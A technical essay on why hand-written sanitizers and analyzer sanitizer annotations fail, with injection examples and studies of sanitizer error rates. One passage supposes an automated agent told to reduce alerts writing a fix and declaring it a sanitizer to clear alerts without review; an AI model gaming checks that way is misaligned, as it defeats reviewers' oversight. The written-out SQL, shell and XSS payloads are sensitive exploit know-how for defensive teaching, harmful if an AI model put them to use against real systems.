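The confusion persists among people who review plugins. *WordPress Plugin Team Appears to Not Understand Proper Use of SQL Escaping* (Plugin Vulnerabilities, 2024) describes an update to the plugin Optimize Database after Deleting Revisions. Its developer had changed the SQL code to satisfy the directory's reviewers, and the new version applied `esc_sql` to unquoted table names. Plugin Vulnerabilities, which was in a dispute with the reviewers at the time, called the code insecure but didn't claim that anyone could exploit it. The table name in the line it printed came from a prefix and the fixed word `posts`, and an attacker may have no control over either.

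A taint rule that accepts `esc_sql` records that the function is meant for SQL, but not whether the grammar requires a value or a name where the text is inserted.

### Changes after the sanitizer has run

Both of these patches escape quotes, and both put the result into `WHERE name = '…'` on a standard SQL database:

```js
// inadequate
const name = decodeURIComponent(escapeQuotes(req.query.name));

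// adequate
const name = escapeQuotes(decodeURIComponent(req.query.name));
```

`decodeURIComponent` turns the codes used in web addresses back into characters, and `%27` is the code for a single quote. Suppose the parameter holds `x%27 OR 1=1 -- `. (The web framework decodes each address once, so the visitor sends `%2527` to produce `%27`.) In the inadequate patch, `escapeQuotes` runs first and changes nothing because the value contains no quote. Decoding then produces a quote, and the query contains `'x' OR 1=1 -- '`.

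The alert condition can't distinguish these patches because both paths run through the same two calls. To do so, the analyzer would have to represent the state of the text when it reaches the sink, but it stops following a path at a barrier and so doesn't have that information.

CodeQL's *Double escaping or unescaping* warns about a related mistake, in which a program unescapes text twice and undoes the sanitization. Patchstack's *SQL injection*, a training page for plugin security researchers, gives a WordPress example that builds a query with the recommended function `prepare()`, then passes the finished query through `stripslashes()`, which removes the backslashes that `prepare()` put in front of quotes. The query also inserts its value through `%1s`. According to WordPress, `prepare()` adds no quotes around placeholders of that form, so the escaping would have helped little even without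 `stripslashes()`.

Joining two pieces of text can have the same effect as decoding. A filter that deletes `../` until none remains passes `.` and `./secrets` unchanged, because neither contains `../`. If the program joins them after filtering, it gets `../secrets`.

### Text that two programs interpret

Many server programs run other programs by composing a command for the shell. Python's `shlex.quote` makes a piece of text into a single word of that command, so a semicolon in the text can't start a second command:

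```python
# inadequate
subprocess.run("git ls-remote " + shlex.quote(url), shell=True)

# the url can't become an option
subprocess.run(["git", "ls-remote", "--", url])
```

The shell passes the word to `git`, which has its own syntax and treats a word that starts with two dashes as an option. The input `--upload-pack=/tmp/x` contains no characters special to the shell, so `shlex.quote` returns it unchanged, and `git` interprets it as an instruction to run the program `/tmp/x`. CodeQL's *Second order command injection* describes this attack on `git ls-remote`. The bare `--` in the safer version marks the end of the options.

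CodeQL's *Module UnsafeShellCommandConstruction*, which covers Python libraries that build shell commands from their callers' input, lists `shlex.quote` as a sanitizer. This is correct for the shell, but the entry doesn't address how the called program treats an argument that begins with a dash.

To keep user input from being read as an option in Go programs, CodeQL's *Command built from user-controlled sources* suggests either the `--` separator or a check that rejects addresses starting with `--`. That check would let through `-u/tmp/x`, and `git clone` accepts `-u` as a short form of `--upload-pack`. CodeQL's *Module CommandInjection* also lists the two-dash check as a guard for command injection in general. Going by that description, the check would suppress an alert even when a Go program inserts the text directly into a shell command, where `x; id` runs a second command without any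 dashes.

Web pages have a similar problem when the server writes input into a script:

```js
// inadequate
`<script>const orderId = ${escapeHtml(id)};</script>`

// adequate for text
`<script>const orderId =
  ${JSON.stringify(id).replace(/</g, "\\u003C")};</script>`
```

`escapeHtml` replaces angle brackets, ampersands and quotes with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters. The input `alert(1)` contains none of these, so it reaches the script unchanged and the browser runs it. `JSON.stringify` stops that attack by turning the input into a quoted JavaScript string. CodeQL's *Improper code sanitization* explains that this isn't enough alone, because input containing `</script>` can break out of the script block. The browser looks for the closing tag before it parses the JavaScript, so a tag inside a quoted string still ends the script. Encoding `<` as well prevents this.

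A cross-site scripting rule that accepts `escapeHtml` for the whole page doesn't distinguish a paragraph from a script block.

### Checks on the wrong text

Guards can fail by testing too little of the input, or the wrong input. This Go program pings a host that the user names:

```go
// inadequate
ok, _ := regexp.MatchString(`[a-z0-9.]+`, host)
if ok { exec.Command("sh", "-c", "ping -c 1 " + host).Run() }

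// adequate
ok, _ := regexp.MatchString(`^[a-z0-9.]+$`, host)
if ok { exec.Command("sh", "-c", "ping -c 1 " + host).Run() }
```

Without the anchors `^` and `$`, the pattern matches if any part of the text fits. `localhost; id` passes because `localhost` fits, and the shell then runs `id` as a second command. CodeQL describes the same unconditional regular-expression guard for command injection in Go as for redirects. Under that description, both the anchored and unanchored checks clear the alert, although the unanchored check validates only part of `host` and the shell interprets all of it.

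Anchoring a regular expression at only one end isn't enough, and the other end is easy to overlook. CodeQL's *Incomplete regular expression for hostnames* describes a redirect that should lead only to `example.com` or two of its subdomains. The page points out that an unescaped dot in the pattern matches any character, so `wwwXexample.com` passes. But its suggested replacement, `/^((www|beta)\.)?example\.com/`, has no anchor at the end, so it accepts `example.com.evil.test`.

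A WordPress plugin combined an unanchored pattern with escaping for the wrong position in the query. In the code Plugin Vulnerabilities (2024) printed, the plugin passed an `ORDER BY` value through `esc_sql` and then checked it against a pattern that began `url|hint_type|status`, which matches any text containing `url`. The developer released a new version in response to a vulnerability report, but Plugin Vulnerabilities found that it was still vulnerable.

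A perfectly good pattern can also test the wrong value:

```js
// inadequate
function isValidOrder(o) { return /^\d+$/.test(o.customer); }

// adequate for the query below
function isValidOrder(o) { return /^\d+$/.test(o.id); }

const order = req.body;
if (!isValidOrder(order)) return res.sendStatus(400);
const q = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + order.id;
```

A visitor sends `17` as the customer and `0 OR 1=1` as the order number. The inadequate check tests only the customer, so the input passes. If the analyzer accepts `isValidOrder` as a guard, perhaps because its name contains "valid", it then treats `order` and any field read from it as safe. It doesn't track which field the check covered or which field the query uses.

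Analyzers can still catch some mismatches. The redirect example on CodeQL's hostname page tests the variable `host` and then redirects to a separate variable, `url`. An analyzer that applies a guard only to the variable the guard tests should keep its alert on `url`.

### PHPMailer's first fix

In December 2016, the developers of PHPMailer, a PHP library for sending email, used PHP's standard function for quoting shell arguments to try to fix a command injection flaw. The fix failed because the sink also applied its own escaping.

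PHPMailer could send messages through PHP's built-in `mail()` function, which runs the server's `sendmail` program by way of a shell. It passed along the sender's address as an option:

```php
// before version 5.2.18
$params = sprintf('-f%s', $this->Sender);

// version 5.2.18
$params = sprintf('-f%s', escapeshellarg($this->Sender));
```

PHPMailer validated email addresses before passing them to `sendmail`, but a valid address could still contain an executable command, according to PHPMailer's *About the CVE 2016 10033 and CVE 2016 10045 vulnerabilities*. An email address may contain quoted text with spaces before the @ sign, so an attacker could include additional `sendmail` options there. The `-X` option specifies a log file, which an attacker could use to place code on the server. Many contact forms were exposed because they used the visitor's address as the sender.

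`escapeshellarg` wraps its argument in single quotes. If the argument contains a single quote, the function closes the quoted text, adds a backslash and a quote, and reopens the quoted text. This would have kept the address as a single argument if PHPMailer had passed it directly to a shell. But according to the copy of the PHP manual in Debian's *mail.xml*, `mail()` also runs its options through `escapeshellcmd`, which still allows extra parameters.

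A message by Golunski (2016), in *PHPMailer &lt; 5.2.18 Remote Code Execution*, quotes a test of the two functions together. The address in the test was harmless:

```text
sender address            "from ' -Xstuff"@host.tld
after escapeshellarg()    '"from '\'' -Xstuff"@host.tld'
after escapeshellcmd()    '\"from '\\'' -Xstuff\"@host.tld\'
```

In the middle line, the backslash makes the quote after it an ordinary character. `escapeshellcmd` then adds a second backslash before the first. The shell reads the two backslashes as one ordinary backslash and the two quotes after them as empty quoted text, so the next space falls outside any quotes and ends the word. `sendmail` received `-Xstuff"@host.tld'` as a separate option. The test machine's version of `sendmail` doesn't support `-X`, so this run showed that the argument could be split but didn't complete an attack.

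Golunski, who had found the original flaw, had already reported the bypass to the project on 26 December. He published it two days later, before a patch was available, saying that others were already discussing it in public. GitHub's *GHSA-4pc3-96mx-wwc8* and NVD's *CVE-2016-10045* both attribute the second vulnerability to an incorrect fix for the first and list versions before 5.2.20 as affected. PHPMailer's security notices agree, listing the first fix in 5.2.18 and the second in 5.2.20 on 28 December, although the project's longer account numbers the releases inconsistently.

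The second fix dropped `escapeshellarg`. Solar Designer (2016), in *PHPMailer &lt; 5.2.20 Remote Code Execution PoC 0day Exploit (CVE-2016-10045)*, described the new code as checking the address one character at a time and accepting only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. Solar Designer, who had also run the test above, objected that the accepted letters depended on the server's language settings and preferred an explicit list from a to z. The check rejects some valid email addresses, which PHPMailer's developers accepted because they saw no safe way to escape them. As a workaround, GitHub's advisory recommends sending mail to the local server over SMTP, the standard mail protocol, which avoids `mail()`.

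Golunski found and reported both flaws, so the developers weren't trying to clear an analyzer's alert. But a taint rule that lists `escapeshellarg` as a sanitizer for shell commands would have accepted the 5.2.18 fix. Elsewhere, PHPMailer called `sendmail` without using `mail()`. That code passed the sender's address only through `escapeshellarg`, so the interference that broke the fix couldn't occur. The rule would treat both calls alike, because the difference between them lies inside `mail()`.

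## What happens when a project declares its own sanitizers?

Veracode is a commercial scanner that lets developers mark their own Java and .NET functions as sanitizers. This function is marked as a protection against attacks on file paths:

```java
@FilePathCleanser
public static String validateFile(String file) {
    return file;
}
```

Veracode's *How To Use Custom Cleanser* gives an example of an annotated function that returns its input unchanged, and points out that the platform honors the annotation even though the function protects nothing. Veracode doesn't assess whether an annotated method is valid or whether developers use it properly, and it strongly advises customers to have a security team vet the method first.

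Other analyzers also accept a project's sanitizer annotations without checking them. The built-in lists also depend on someone's judgment, but they mostly describe library functions that many programs share. An in-house function may have been read only by the person who wrote it.

### A CodeQL entry, field by field

CodeQL has accepted annotations as plain configuration since version 2.25.2, which GitHub announced in April 2026. A project writes rows into a YAML file, using `barrierModel` for sanitizers and `barrierGuardModel` for guards. GitHub's *Customizing library models for C and C++* explains the row for `mysql_real_escape_string`, which writes an escaped copy of a string into a buffer:

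```yaml
["", "", False, "mysql_real_escape_string", "", "",
 "Argument[*1]", "sql-injection", "manual"]
```

| Field | Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `""` | Namespace (none here) |
| 2 | `""` | Class (none, because the function stands alone) |
| 3 | `False` | Whether the row also covers methods that override this one |
| 4 | `"mysql_real_escape_string"` | Function name |
| 5 | `""` | Parameter types, for telling apart functions that share a name |
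| 6 | `""` | Left empty |
| 7 | `"Argument[*1]"` | The value that becomes safe: whatever the second argument points to |
| 8 | `"sql-injection"` | The kind of flaw, which selects the queries the row affects |
| 9 | `"manual"` | Where the row came from |

Only field 8 describes what the function protects against, and it names a whole family of flaws. GitHub's example puts the escaped text between quotes, in `WHERE name = '%s'`, but the row has no field for the sink context, so it would also apply to the unquoted `WHERE id = %s`.

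A guard row has one more field, which specifies the result that means the input was accepted. In GitHub's example, the function `is_safe` must return `true`. The sample program then passes the user's input to the database as the entire query, so `is_safe` would have to recognize acceptable SQL statements. But the row would be the same if `is_safe` only checked the length of the input.

Setting field 3 to `True` extends a row to every overriding method, including methods written later. CodeQL also combines the rows from all files, so a row in one file can't cancel a row in another. A bad row stays in effect until somebody finds and removes it.

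### Snyk's four types

Snyk Code, another commercial analyzer, also asks how the function works. According to Snyk's *Custom sanitizers*, a team registers a function under its full name and picks one of four types:

| Type | What the analyzer treats as safe |
| --- | --- |
| Flow through | The function's return value |
| If true | The argument, on the branch where the function returned true |
| If false | The argument, on the branch where the function returned false |
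| Any usage | The argument, from the call onward |

"Any usage" is for functions that clean a value in place or throw an exception when the value is bad. Snyk illustrates each type with a short Java function. These examples aren't meant as model defenses, but two of them show how much an annotation can leave out.

The flow-through example is an `escapeHtml` function that replaces `<` and `>` with codes and leaves everything else alone. Snyk's sample program puts the result between tags:

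```java
// adequate
"<html><body>" + escapeHtml(comment) + "</body></html>"

// inadequate
"<input value=\"" + escapeHtml(comment) + "\">"
```

The first line is safe because it puts the output between tags, where an attacker needs a `<` to start a new element. The second line, which is not in Snyk's documentation, puts the same output inside a quoted attribute. The input `" autofocus onfocus="alert(1)` contains no angle brackets, but it closes the attribute and adds two more, and the browser runs the script as soon as the page loads. Both lines are XSS sinks, so an XSS entry for `escapeHtml` clears the alert on both.

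The if-false example is `containsJavascriptProtocol`, which returns true if an address starts with `javascript:`. The sample program rejects such addresses and redirects the visitor to any other address in the request. `https://evil.test/login` passes the check, so the program has an open redirect, a flaw that lets an attacker send out links that start with a trusted site's address but lead elsewhere. The function only detects the prefix, but the annotation marks every address without it as a safe destination. An adequate check would compare the destination with a list of permitted sites.

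Teams can limit a Snyk annotation to one rule. They select one or more rule keys for each sanitizer, according to Snyk's *Configure Rule Extensions*, and Snyk's *Supported rules* lists separate keys for XSS, open redirects and SQL injection. A team can therefore register `escapeHtml` for XSS without affecting its SQL alerts. The limit doesn't help with either mistake above, because the attribute falls under the XSS rule and the redirect under the open-redirect rule.

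Snyk warns that the wrong type can cause false negatives, meaning flaws that the analyzer misses. Snyk's *FAQ &amp; troubleshooting* singles out "any usage" on a function that doesn't sanitize on every path. Take `isAlphaNumeric`, Snyk's example for "if true", which accepts only letters and digits:

```java
SecurityUtils.isAlphaNumeric(username);  // result ignored
var filePath = "/var/user_profiles/" + username + "/avatar.png";
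```

The check is strict enough for this path, but the program ignores its result. When the function is registered with the correct type, the analyzer keeps the alert because no branch depends on that result. If the function were registered as "any usage", calling it would be enough to clear the alert.

### How far an annotation reaches

Some tools let a project write a single annotation that covers every kind of flaw. Pysa, the taint analyzer in Meta's Pyre toolkit for Python, has a marker called `@Sanitize` that removes all taint by default. Pyre's *Pysa (Static Analysis for Security)* applies it to the HTML-escaping function of Django, a web framework, and explains that Pysa would then also stop reporting SQL injection whenever a program HTML-escaped the value first.

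Pyre recommends narrower forms, but they have to be narrow in the right way:

```python
# still hides SQL injection
@Sanitize(TaintInTaintOut[TaintSource[UserControlled]])

# affects XSS only
@Sanitize(TaintInTaintOut[TaintSink[XSS]])
```

The version limited by source removes only the "user-controlled" label from text that passes through the function. But Pyre's sample rule for SQL injection depends on that label, so the SQL alert disappears. The version limited by sink leaves the SQL alert in place.

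Pyre's documentation also includes the line `django.http.request.HttpRequest.GET: Sanitize`, which would make the analyzer treat every query parameter on a Django site as safe for every rule. The line demonstrates the syntax, and the documentation includes a warning that some of its examples may be a bad idea to use.

The taint analysis in Psalm, an analyzer for PHP, openly relies on developers to escape values correctly. One of Psalm's examples escapes quotes in an `id` that the query leaves unquoted, which is the same error as in the escaping patch for the order lookup. Psalm's annotations go in a comment above the function and name a type of taint. According to Psalm's *Security analysis annotations*, a developer can also write `~` before a type to mean every type except that one, including custom types that other annotations register later. An escaping function marked `~sql` would therefore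 count as safe for kinds of flaws that the project hadn't defined when the developer wrote the annotation.

Psalm also has an annotation, `@psalm-taint-unescape`, for functions that undo escaping. If a project marks its decoding functions this way, the analyzer may catch text that the program escapes and then decodes.

CAST, which analyzes large business applications, reads annotations from XML files. A file in the general location applies to every rule, while a copy in a rule's own folder applies only to that rule. CAST's *User Input Security* uses `encodeForSQL` to show why rules need separate annotations, since a call to that function shouldn't stop a search for XSS. CAST also generates some models of library functions automatically, but it never declares sanitizers this way, because a wrong guess would hide real flaws.

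| Tool | Where the annotation goes | Narrowest documented scope | What has to happen before it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub's CodeQL | YAML file, in the repository or a shared pack | One kind of flaw | The scan loads the file |
| Snyk | Web settings or an API | One rule | Somebody with permission publishes it |
| Semgrep | The rule itself | That rule | The scan uses the edited rule |
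| Veracode | Above the function | One of five classes of flaws | An administrator enables the feature |
| Psalm | Comment above the function | One type of taint | The scan reads the comment |
| Pyre's Pysa | Model file | One source or sink type, on one parameter | The scan loads the file |
| CAST | XML file on the analysis machine | One of eight rules | The scan loads the file |

The security platform Aikido accepts plain-English annotations for rules that support its automated triage of alerts. One example in Aikido's *Custom Code Context for SAST Rules* marks every value returned by a given library's functions as trusted. Another names a single helper and describes it as enforcing a strict list of allowed values. Unlike a bare function name, that description gives a reviewer a specific claim to compare with the code.

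### Three ways an annotation magnifies a mistake

The escaping patch silences one alert on one line. An annotation for `escapeQuotes` would have a much larger effect.

When a project declares a function as a sanitizer, the analyzer clears every alert that matches the declaration. Snyk's advice on structuring code includes a function called `PathIsSafe`, which accepts any path that doesn't contain `..`. In one example, the program deletes a PDF file from a path that starts with `addressLabelPath`. If that is a fixed folder, rejecting `..` keeps the deletion inside it. In another example, the program deletes the file at `path` with no folder prepended. If `path` comes from a request, a visitor can delete the shop's database by sending `/var/lib/shop/orders.db`, which contains no `..`. One annotation for `PathIsSafe` clears the alerts on both deletions, and the person adding it may have looked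 at only one of them.

The effect can extend beyond one project. GitHub (2024) introduced shared model packs for whole organizations, which apply to every repository that uses the default scanning setup. Code scanning downloads the latest version of each pack by default, so a bad row in a new version would reach those repositories without any change to them. Snyk can likewise apply an annotation to all of a customer's organizations in one group.

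An annotation also survives later edits to the function. It identifies the function by name, so the analyzer has no reason to react when the body changes. Suppose the shop declares `escapeQuotes` as a sanitizer at a time when every call puts the result between quotes. A year later, customers complain that accented names show up as `%C3%A9`, and a developer adds decoding to the shared function:

```js
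function escapeQuotes(s) {
  return decodeURIComponent(s.replace(/'/g, "''"));
}
```

Now `x%27 OR 1=1 -- ` comes out with an unpaired quote and can inject SQL into all of those queries. The edit doesn't change the queries, and the analyzer still stops tracking taint at `escapeQuotes`, so it raises no alert.

Pysa has a less obvious version of this problem. Pyre's documentation includes an example function that displays its argument only if the argument is on a short list of safe strings. The function's annotation makes Pysa ignore any XSS sink that the argument reaches inside the function. If somebody later adds code to the function that displays the argument without the check, Pysa will ignore that too.

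Snyk's *Identify your sanitizer's FQN* (fully qualified name) says that the analyzer may identify some chained PHP calls only by the method's short name, such as `escape`. Snyk tells teams to make sure the name is unique within their code. It may be unique when they register it, but it stops being unique if somebody adds another `escape` method. One of the guide's naming examples, a JavaScript function called `escapeSql`, has the same body as `escapeQuotes`.

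A developer can often add the annotation in the same change as the fix. GitHub says that code scanning automatically detects model packs in a repository's `.github/codeql/extensions` folder, so one pull request could contain a new escaping function, a call to it and the model pack row that makes CodeQL treat the function as a sanitizer. If the scan of that pull request loads the row, the alert closes. This is even easier in Psalm and Veracode, where the annotation sits directly above the function.

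A post by TWilliamson173102 in *Using the Veracode Java annotations* shows how a sanitizer annotation can go wrong. The developer had put all five Veracode annotations on a method that takes an address, assigns a cleaned address to its own parameter and returns nothing. In Java, that assignment doesn't change the caller's copy, so the caller keeps using the original address unless code omitted from the post throws an exception. The developer asked why Veracode still flagged every call. A reply explained that the feature is off until an administrator enables it, so the annotations on this apparently ineffective method hadn't suppressed the alerts.

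### Why projects still need them

A vendor can't list functions it has never seen, so without annotations, a project with its own sound sanitizers gets a false alarm wherever it uses them. Veracode's *About custom cleansers* observes that many large organizations maintain their own cleansing libraries, which its scanner may not recognize. Sajadi and colleagues ran into the same limit when they tried to make CodeQL recognize more sanitizers.

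An analyzer that doesn't recognize in-house functions can also encourage worse code. In the forum post *Refactor this code to not place tainted, user-controlled data in the header*, Bhuvana described a check on an identifier in a Java program. SonarQube, SonarSource's scanner, accepted the check when the regular expression was written directly in the request handler, but the alert came back when Bhuvana moved the same test into a shared validation class. The version was old, and the person who replied recommended upgrading. Still, a developer who wanted a clean scan would have an incentive to copy the pattern into every handler, where each copy can acquire its own mistakes. SonarQube supports custom sanitizers, but according to the reply, they required the Enterprise Edition or above.

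Some functions return safe data even though they aren't ordinary sanitizers. Pyre's example is `hmac.digest`, which computes a cryptographic code from a message. An attacker who supplies the message can't predict the output well enough to turn it into a command, so the analyzer doesn't need to track the taint further.

The realistic alternative to an annotation is to dismiss each false alarm individually. Somebody who dismisses 50 similar alerts is unlikely to look closely at the last 20. If the team declares the function once, it can put that effort into a single careful review. Developers then have a good reason to call the reviewed function instead of writing a new one, but both benefits depend on the team doing the review.

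### Narrow scope

The simplest safeguard is to declare each sanitizer as narrowly as the tool allows, limiting it to one rule, one kind of flaw or one parameter. Veracode's guide recommends only the file-path annotation, because the other flaws it covers already have widely used sanitizers or standard solutions. CAST says that no sanitizer is good enough for operating-system commands and that user input shouldn't reach them at all.

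The US Department of Veterans Affairs provides a good example of which sanitizer declarations to accept. Developers who submit code to the department can use custom rules for Fortify, a commercial analyzer. The department's *How to write a Fortify custom rule* describes a function, `cleanseXSS`, that replaces everything except letters, digits, white space and hyphens with a space. The department would accept a rule that declares this function safe for XSS, but would reject one that declares it safe for log forging, in which input adds fake entries to a log. The function keeps line breaks, which count as white space, so an attacker could still start a new line.

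Where a rule can't express the sink context, a project can sometimes build it into the function. This version adds the quotes itself:

```js
function quoteSql(s) { return "'" + s.replace(/'/g, "''") + "'"; }

const q = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + quoteSql(req.query.id);
```

In standard SQL, the output is a complete text value wherever the query expects a value, so `0 OR 1=1` stays data even after `WHERE id =`. A developer could still misuse `quoteSql` by putting another pair of quotes around the call. But then an ordinary name produces `''alice''`, which is a syntax error, so the first normal test would reveal the problem. With `escapeQuotes`, the mistake works perfectly until somebody attacks it. (Parameters remain the better fix for both queries.)

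### Separate approval

If someone other than the person fixing the alert has to approve the annotation, a developer can't clear the alert without review by adding the fix and the annotation in one change. Veracode gives administrators three settings for handling annotations. "None", the default, ignores them. "Propose" marks each affected finding as possibly mitigated and leaves the decision to a reviewer, while "approve" accepts the mitigation automatically, which Veracode doesn't recommend. With either "propose" or "approve", the findings stay on record. Veracode's *Streamlining Scan Results* describes this as an advantage over suppression, because a security team that later finds a fault in the sanitizer can reject the mitigations without scanning again.

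Snyk keeps annotations outside the repository, in settings that require particular permissions, and lets a team save a draft for review. Whether this separates writing a fix from declaring it a sanitizer depends on who holds those permissions. Roth's *Rule Extensions for Snyk Code is now generally available* advertises an "agent-friendly API" through which automated agents can configure annotations at scale. An agent with that access and an instruction to reduce the number of alerts could both write the fix and declare it a sanitizer. Snyk's web interface doesn't let anyone change which rules a saved annotation applies to, but the API does, so an annotation that a reviewer approved for XSS could later be extended to other rules.

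For CodeQL, a project can require a security reviewer to approve any change to the extensions folder. GitHub's *Customize code scanning default setup at scale* (2026) describes how to keep one scanning configuration in a central repository and decide whether individual projects may override it. This covers the configuration file but not the packs that projects keep in their own folders, so a team would still have to monitor those.

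Reviewers also need to see which alerts an annotation removes. Snyk's *Impact testing* describes a trial run that lists every finding a proposed annotation would add or remove. The list would be the same if the function returned its input unchanged, so a shorter report isn't evidence that the function works, and somebody has to read the findings and check each sink. Snyk can't run the trial on an existing annotation, so the trial doesn't help when somebody edits the function later.

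The Department of Veterans Affairs' *How to submit a code review that uses custom rules* requires developers to submit the rule files, scans with and without the custom rules, and an explanation of why the affected findings should be removed. Comparing the two scans shows which findings depend on the project's own claims. The submission fails if a rule removes a valid finding or if the explanation is not detailed enough to judge. The department's *How to Validate a V&V secure code review package* also requires reviewers to check that each declared function performs its expected task. Any project could compare scans with and without its custom rules before each release to reveal alerts that old annotations still hide.

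### Tests tied to the function

Approval covers the function as it was on the day of the review. Veracode recommends unit tests to confirm that the code still reduces the risk. For `escapeQuotes`, a useful test sends text through the database and checks that the same text comes back:

```js
const inputs = ["x' OR 1=1 -- ", "x'' OR 1=1 -- ",
                "x\\' OR 1=1 -- ", "x%27 OR 1=1 -- "];

for (const s of inputs) {
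  const r = await pool.query("SELECT '" + escapeQuotes(s) + "' AS v");
  assert.equal(r.rows[0].v, s);
}
```

If any part of the input ends up outside the quotes, the query fails or returns a different result. The `x''` input exposes the version that replaces only the first quote, and `x%27` exposes the edit that added decoding. The backslash input exposes a database that treats backslashes as escape characters, but only if the test uses the same database product and settings as the live shop.

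The test covers only the position between quotes, so it would miss a new call after `WHERE id =`. It also covers only four inputs, and proving that a function is adequate for every input takes a different kind of analysis. To catch edits that the inputs miss, a project can store a hash of the function's source code next to the annotation and make the build fail if they no longer match. A reviewer then has to look at the new function body before the annotation counts again. The hash should also cover any helper functions the sanitizer calls, since changing one can break the sanitizer too.

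## How often are sanitizers and fixes written by people inadequate?

Reviewing every declared sanitizer takes time, and whether the review is worth it depends on how often people get sanitizers wrong. Three rates are easy to confuse here:

- The inadequate-sanitizer rate is the share of sanitizers in use that fail to protect the position where the program uses them.
- The incomplete-fix rate is the share of security fixes that leave some or all of the vulnerability open.
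- The remaining-flaw rate is the share of cleared alerts whose flaw is still in the code.

The escaping patch would count toward all three. But many inadequate sanitizers were never part of a fix, and a developer can fix a vulnerability incompletely in a project that doesn't run an analyzer.

### Sanitizers on live websites

Earlier tests of sanitizers, including those with the PHP tool Saner, covered a handful of server applications. *Hand Sanitizers in the Wild* (Klein, Barber and colleagues, 2022) searched the 20,000 most popular websites for sanitizers in scripts that run in the visitor's browser and copy part of the page's address into the page. An attacker can put a script into the address and send the link to a victim. No major browser had a built-in sanitizer for this at the time, so developers used a library or wrote their own.

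The team modified Firefox to track taint while a page runs and to record every operation on tainted text. In April and May 2021 they visited about 877,000 pages. They then repeated the visits with attack text in the addresses, because some sanitizers only act if the input contains a dangerous character. The team counted a recorded sequence of operations as a sanitizer if it changed such characters, for instance by replacing `<`, and counted identical sequences only once.

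This produced 817 distinct sanitizers, of which the team could analyze 705. For each one, their software computed which strings the sanitizer could output and checked whether any would run a script at that exact position. It flagged 88 of the 705 (12.5%) as insecure.

The team then tried real attacks on the 88 flagged sanitizers. Ten were no longer testable, and the team bypassed 40 of the other 78, getting a script to run. The paper's headline figure of 51.3% is the bypass rate among those 78. The 40 confirmed bypasses are 5.7% of all 705 sanitizers.

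Some failed attacks don't show that the sanitizer works. In four cases, code elsewhere on the page blocked the attack, for example by splitting the address at every `=`. A later change to that code could make the sanitizer's flaw exploitable. In another 20 cases, the page cut off the part of the address that held the attack.

Some of the 40 successful bypasses might fail in a current browser. Modern browsers automatically encode some characters in addresses, which stops some of these attacks. The team switched this encoding off, arguing that developers shouldn't rely on it because older browsers such as Internet Explorer don't do it.

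Several of the causes are familiar, such as replacing only the first match or encoding angle brackets in text that lands inside a quoted attribute. One sanitizer seems to have been written against a single attack:

```js
function f(v) {
  return v.replace(/'/g, "").replace(/\(/g, "")
    .replace(/\)/g, "").replace(/alert/g, "");
}
```

Security testers often demonstrate XSS with `alert('xss')`, which this function breaks by deleting the quotes, the parentheses and the word `alert`. But it turns the input `` alalertert`1` `` into `` alert`1` ``, a valid function call because JavaScript also accepts backticks in place of parentheses. Another sanitizer deleted `<img>`, `<a>` and `<script>` tags, and the team bypassed it with `<image>`, an obsolete name that browsers still accept.

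Most of the sanitizers were adequate where the team found them, but few would be adequate elsewhere. Klein and colleagues compared the characters that each one handles with OWASP's recommendations:

| Where the output lands | Sanitizers | Handle every recommended character |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HTML outside attributes | 169 | 78 (46%) |
| HTML attribute | 480 | 87 (18%) |
| Script | 55 | 4 (7%) |

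OWASP's lists are strict, so a sanitizer can skip some of the listed characters and still be safe in one position. One sanitizer from the study encodes only the double quote, which is enough inside a double-quoted attribute. If someone changes the attribute to single quotes, the sanitizer no longer protects it.

The built-in function `encodeURIComponent`, which CodeQL's shared XSS rules accept, appeared in 30.8% of the sanitizers. Klein and colleagues point out that it isn't enough to protect against this kind of XSS in general.

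The team found a vulnerable sanitizer on 9.9% of the domains that hosted their own sanitizers, against 4.7% of the domains that used one hosted by a third party. Missing sanitizers were far more common than bad ones. Of the 3,787 domains with relevant data flows, 2,372 had flows that an attacker could exploit directly, while 102 had a sanitizer that the analysis flagged.

### Sanitizers inside applications

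*DjangoChecker* (Steinhauser and Tůma, 2019) studied eight mature Django applications. Its tool records which sanitizers each piece of untrusted text passes through at runtime. It then parses the finished page as a browser would, finds where the text landed and checks whether those sanitizers suit that position.

The unit of counting differs from the website study's. One "sanitization" is a distinct combination of a source, a sequence of sanitizers and a sink, so a function that a program misuses at ten sinks can count ten times. The tool found 661 sanitizations across the eight applications and classified 85 (13%) as incorrect. Steinhauser and Tůma confirmed all 85 by hand. The incorrect share ranged from 0% in the shop software Shuup to 21% in the publishing system Opps.

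Seven of the 85 had no sanitizer. The other 78 had one that didn't fit the position, so the inadequate-sanitizer rate is 78 out of 654, or about 12%.

They also ran two ordinary taint tools on the same applications. Taint Mode for Python, which tracks taint while a program runs, reported the seven cases without a sanitizer and none of the other 78, as expected from the alert condition. PyT, a static analyzer, reported none of the 85, not even the seven without a sanitizer, so sanitizers can't be the whole reason for its poor result.

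Most of the 78 cases with a sanitizer were fairly harmless. In 68 of them, the application had escaped text for HTML and then put it into a web address, where an attacker can often do no more than change a parameter. Netbox, a network management program, accounted for 39 of these. Steinhauser and Tůma ran their own script in 26 of the 85 cases. Only seven of the 85 had no sanitizer, so at least 19 of the scripts got past one.

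Not all of the 78 were bad decisions either, because Django escapes values for HTML automatically, whether or not the developer thinks about it. This default produced all the incorrect sanitizations inside JavaScript strings. Someone writing a patch chooses a function deliberately, and that choice could be better or worse than the default.

A companion study covered applications written in five languages. In Steinhauser and Tůma (2020), in *Database Traffic Interception for Graybox Detection of Stored and Context-Sensitive XSS*, one example shows how HTML escaping can fail even when it encodes every quote. Suppose the shop puts an order's label into a link:

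```html
<a href="#" onclick="show('LABEL')">Show order</a>
```

A customer saves the label `'+alert(1)+'`. The server HTML-escapes the quotes, so a link's attribute contains `show('&#39;+alert(1)+&#39;')`. But the browser decodes the attribute before running its script, so the code becomes `show(''+alert(1)+'')` and `alert(1)` runs when somebody clicks the link. The server should have escaped the label for JavaScript first and then for HTML.

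To find such cases, the researchers modified a database so that it could return test text instead of stored values, then checked how that text appeared in the application's pages. They chose applications with at least five years of development, more than a thousand registered users and security-sensitive data. The applications included the website builder Joomla and OpenEMR, which manages health records.

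| | Django applications | Applications in five languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanitizations | 661 | 2,018 |
| Incorrect | 85 (13%) | 207 (10%) |
| Lowest and highest share | 0% and 21% | 2.5% and 25% |
| Confirmed script execution | 26 | 71 |

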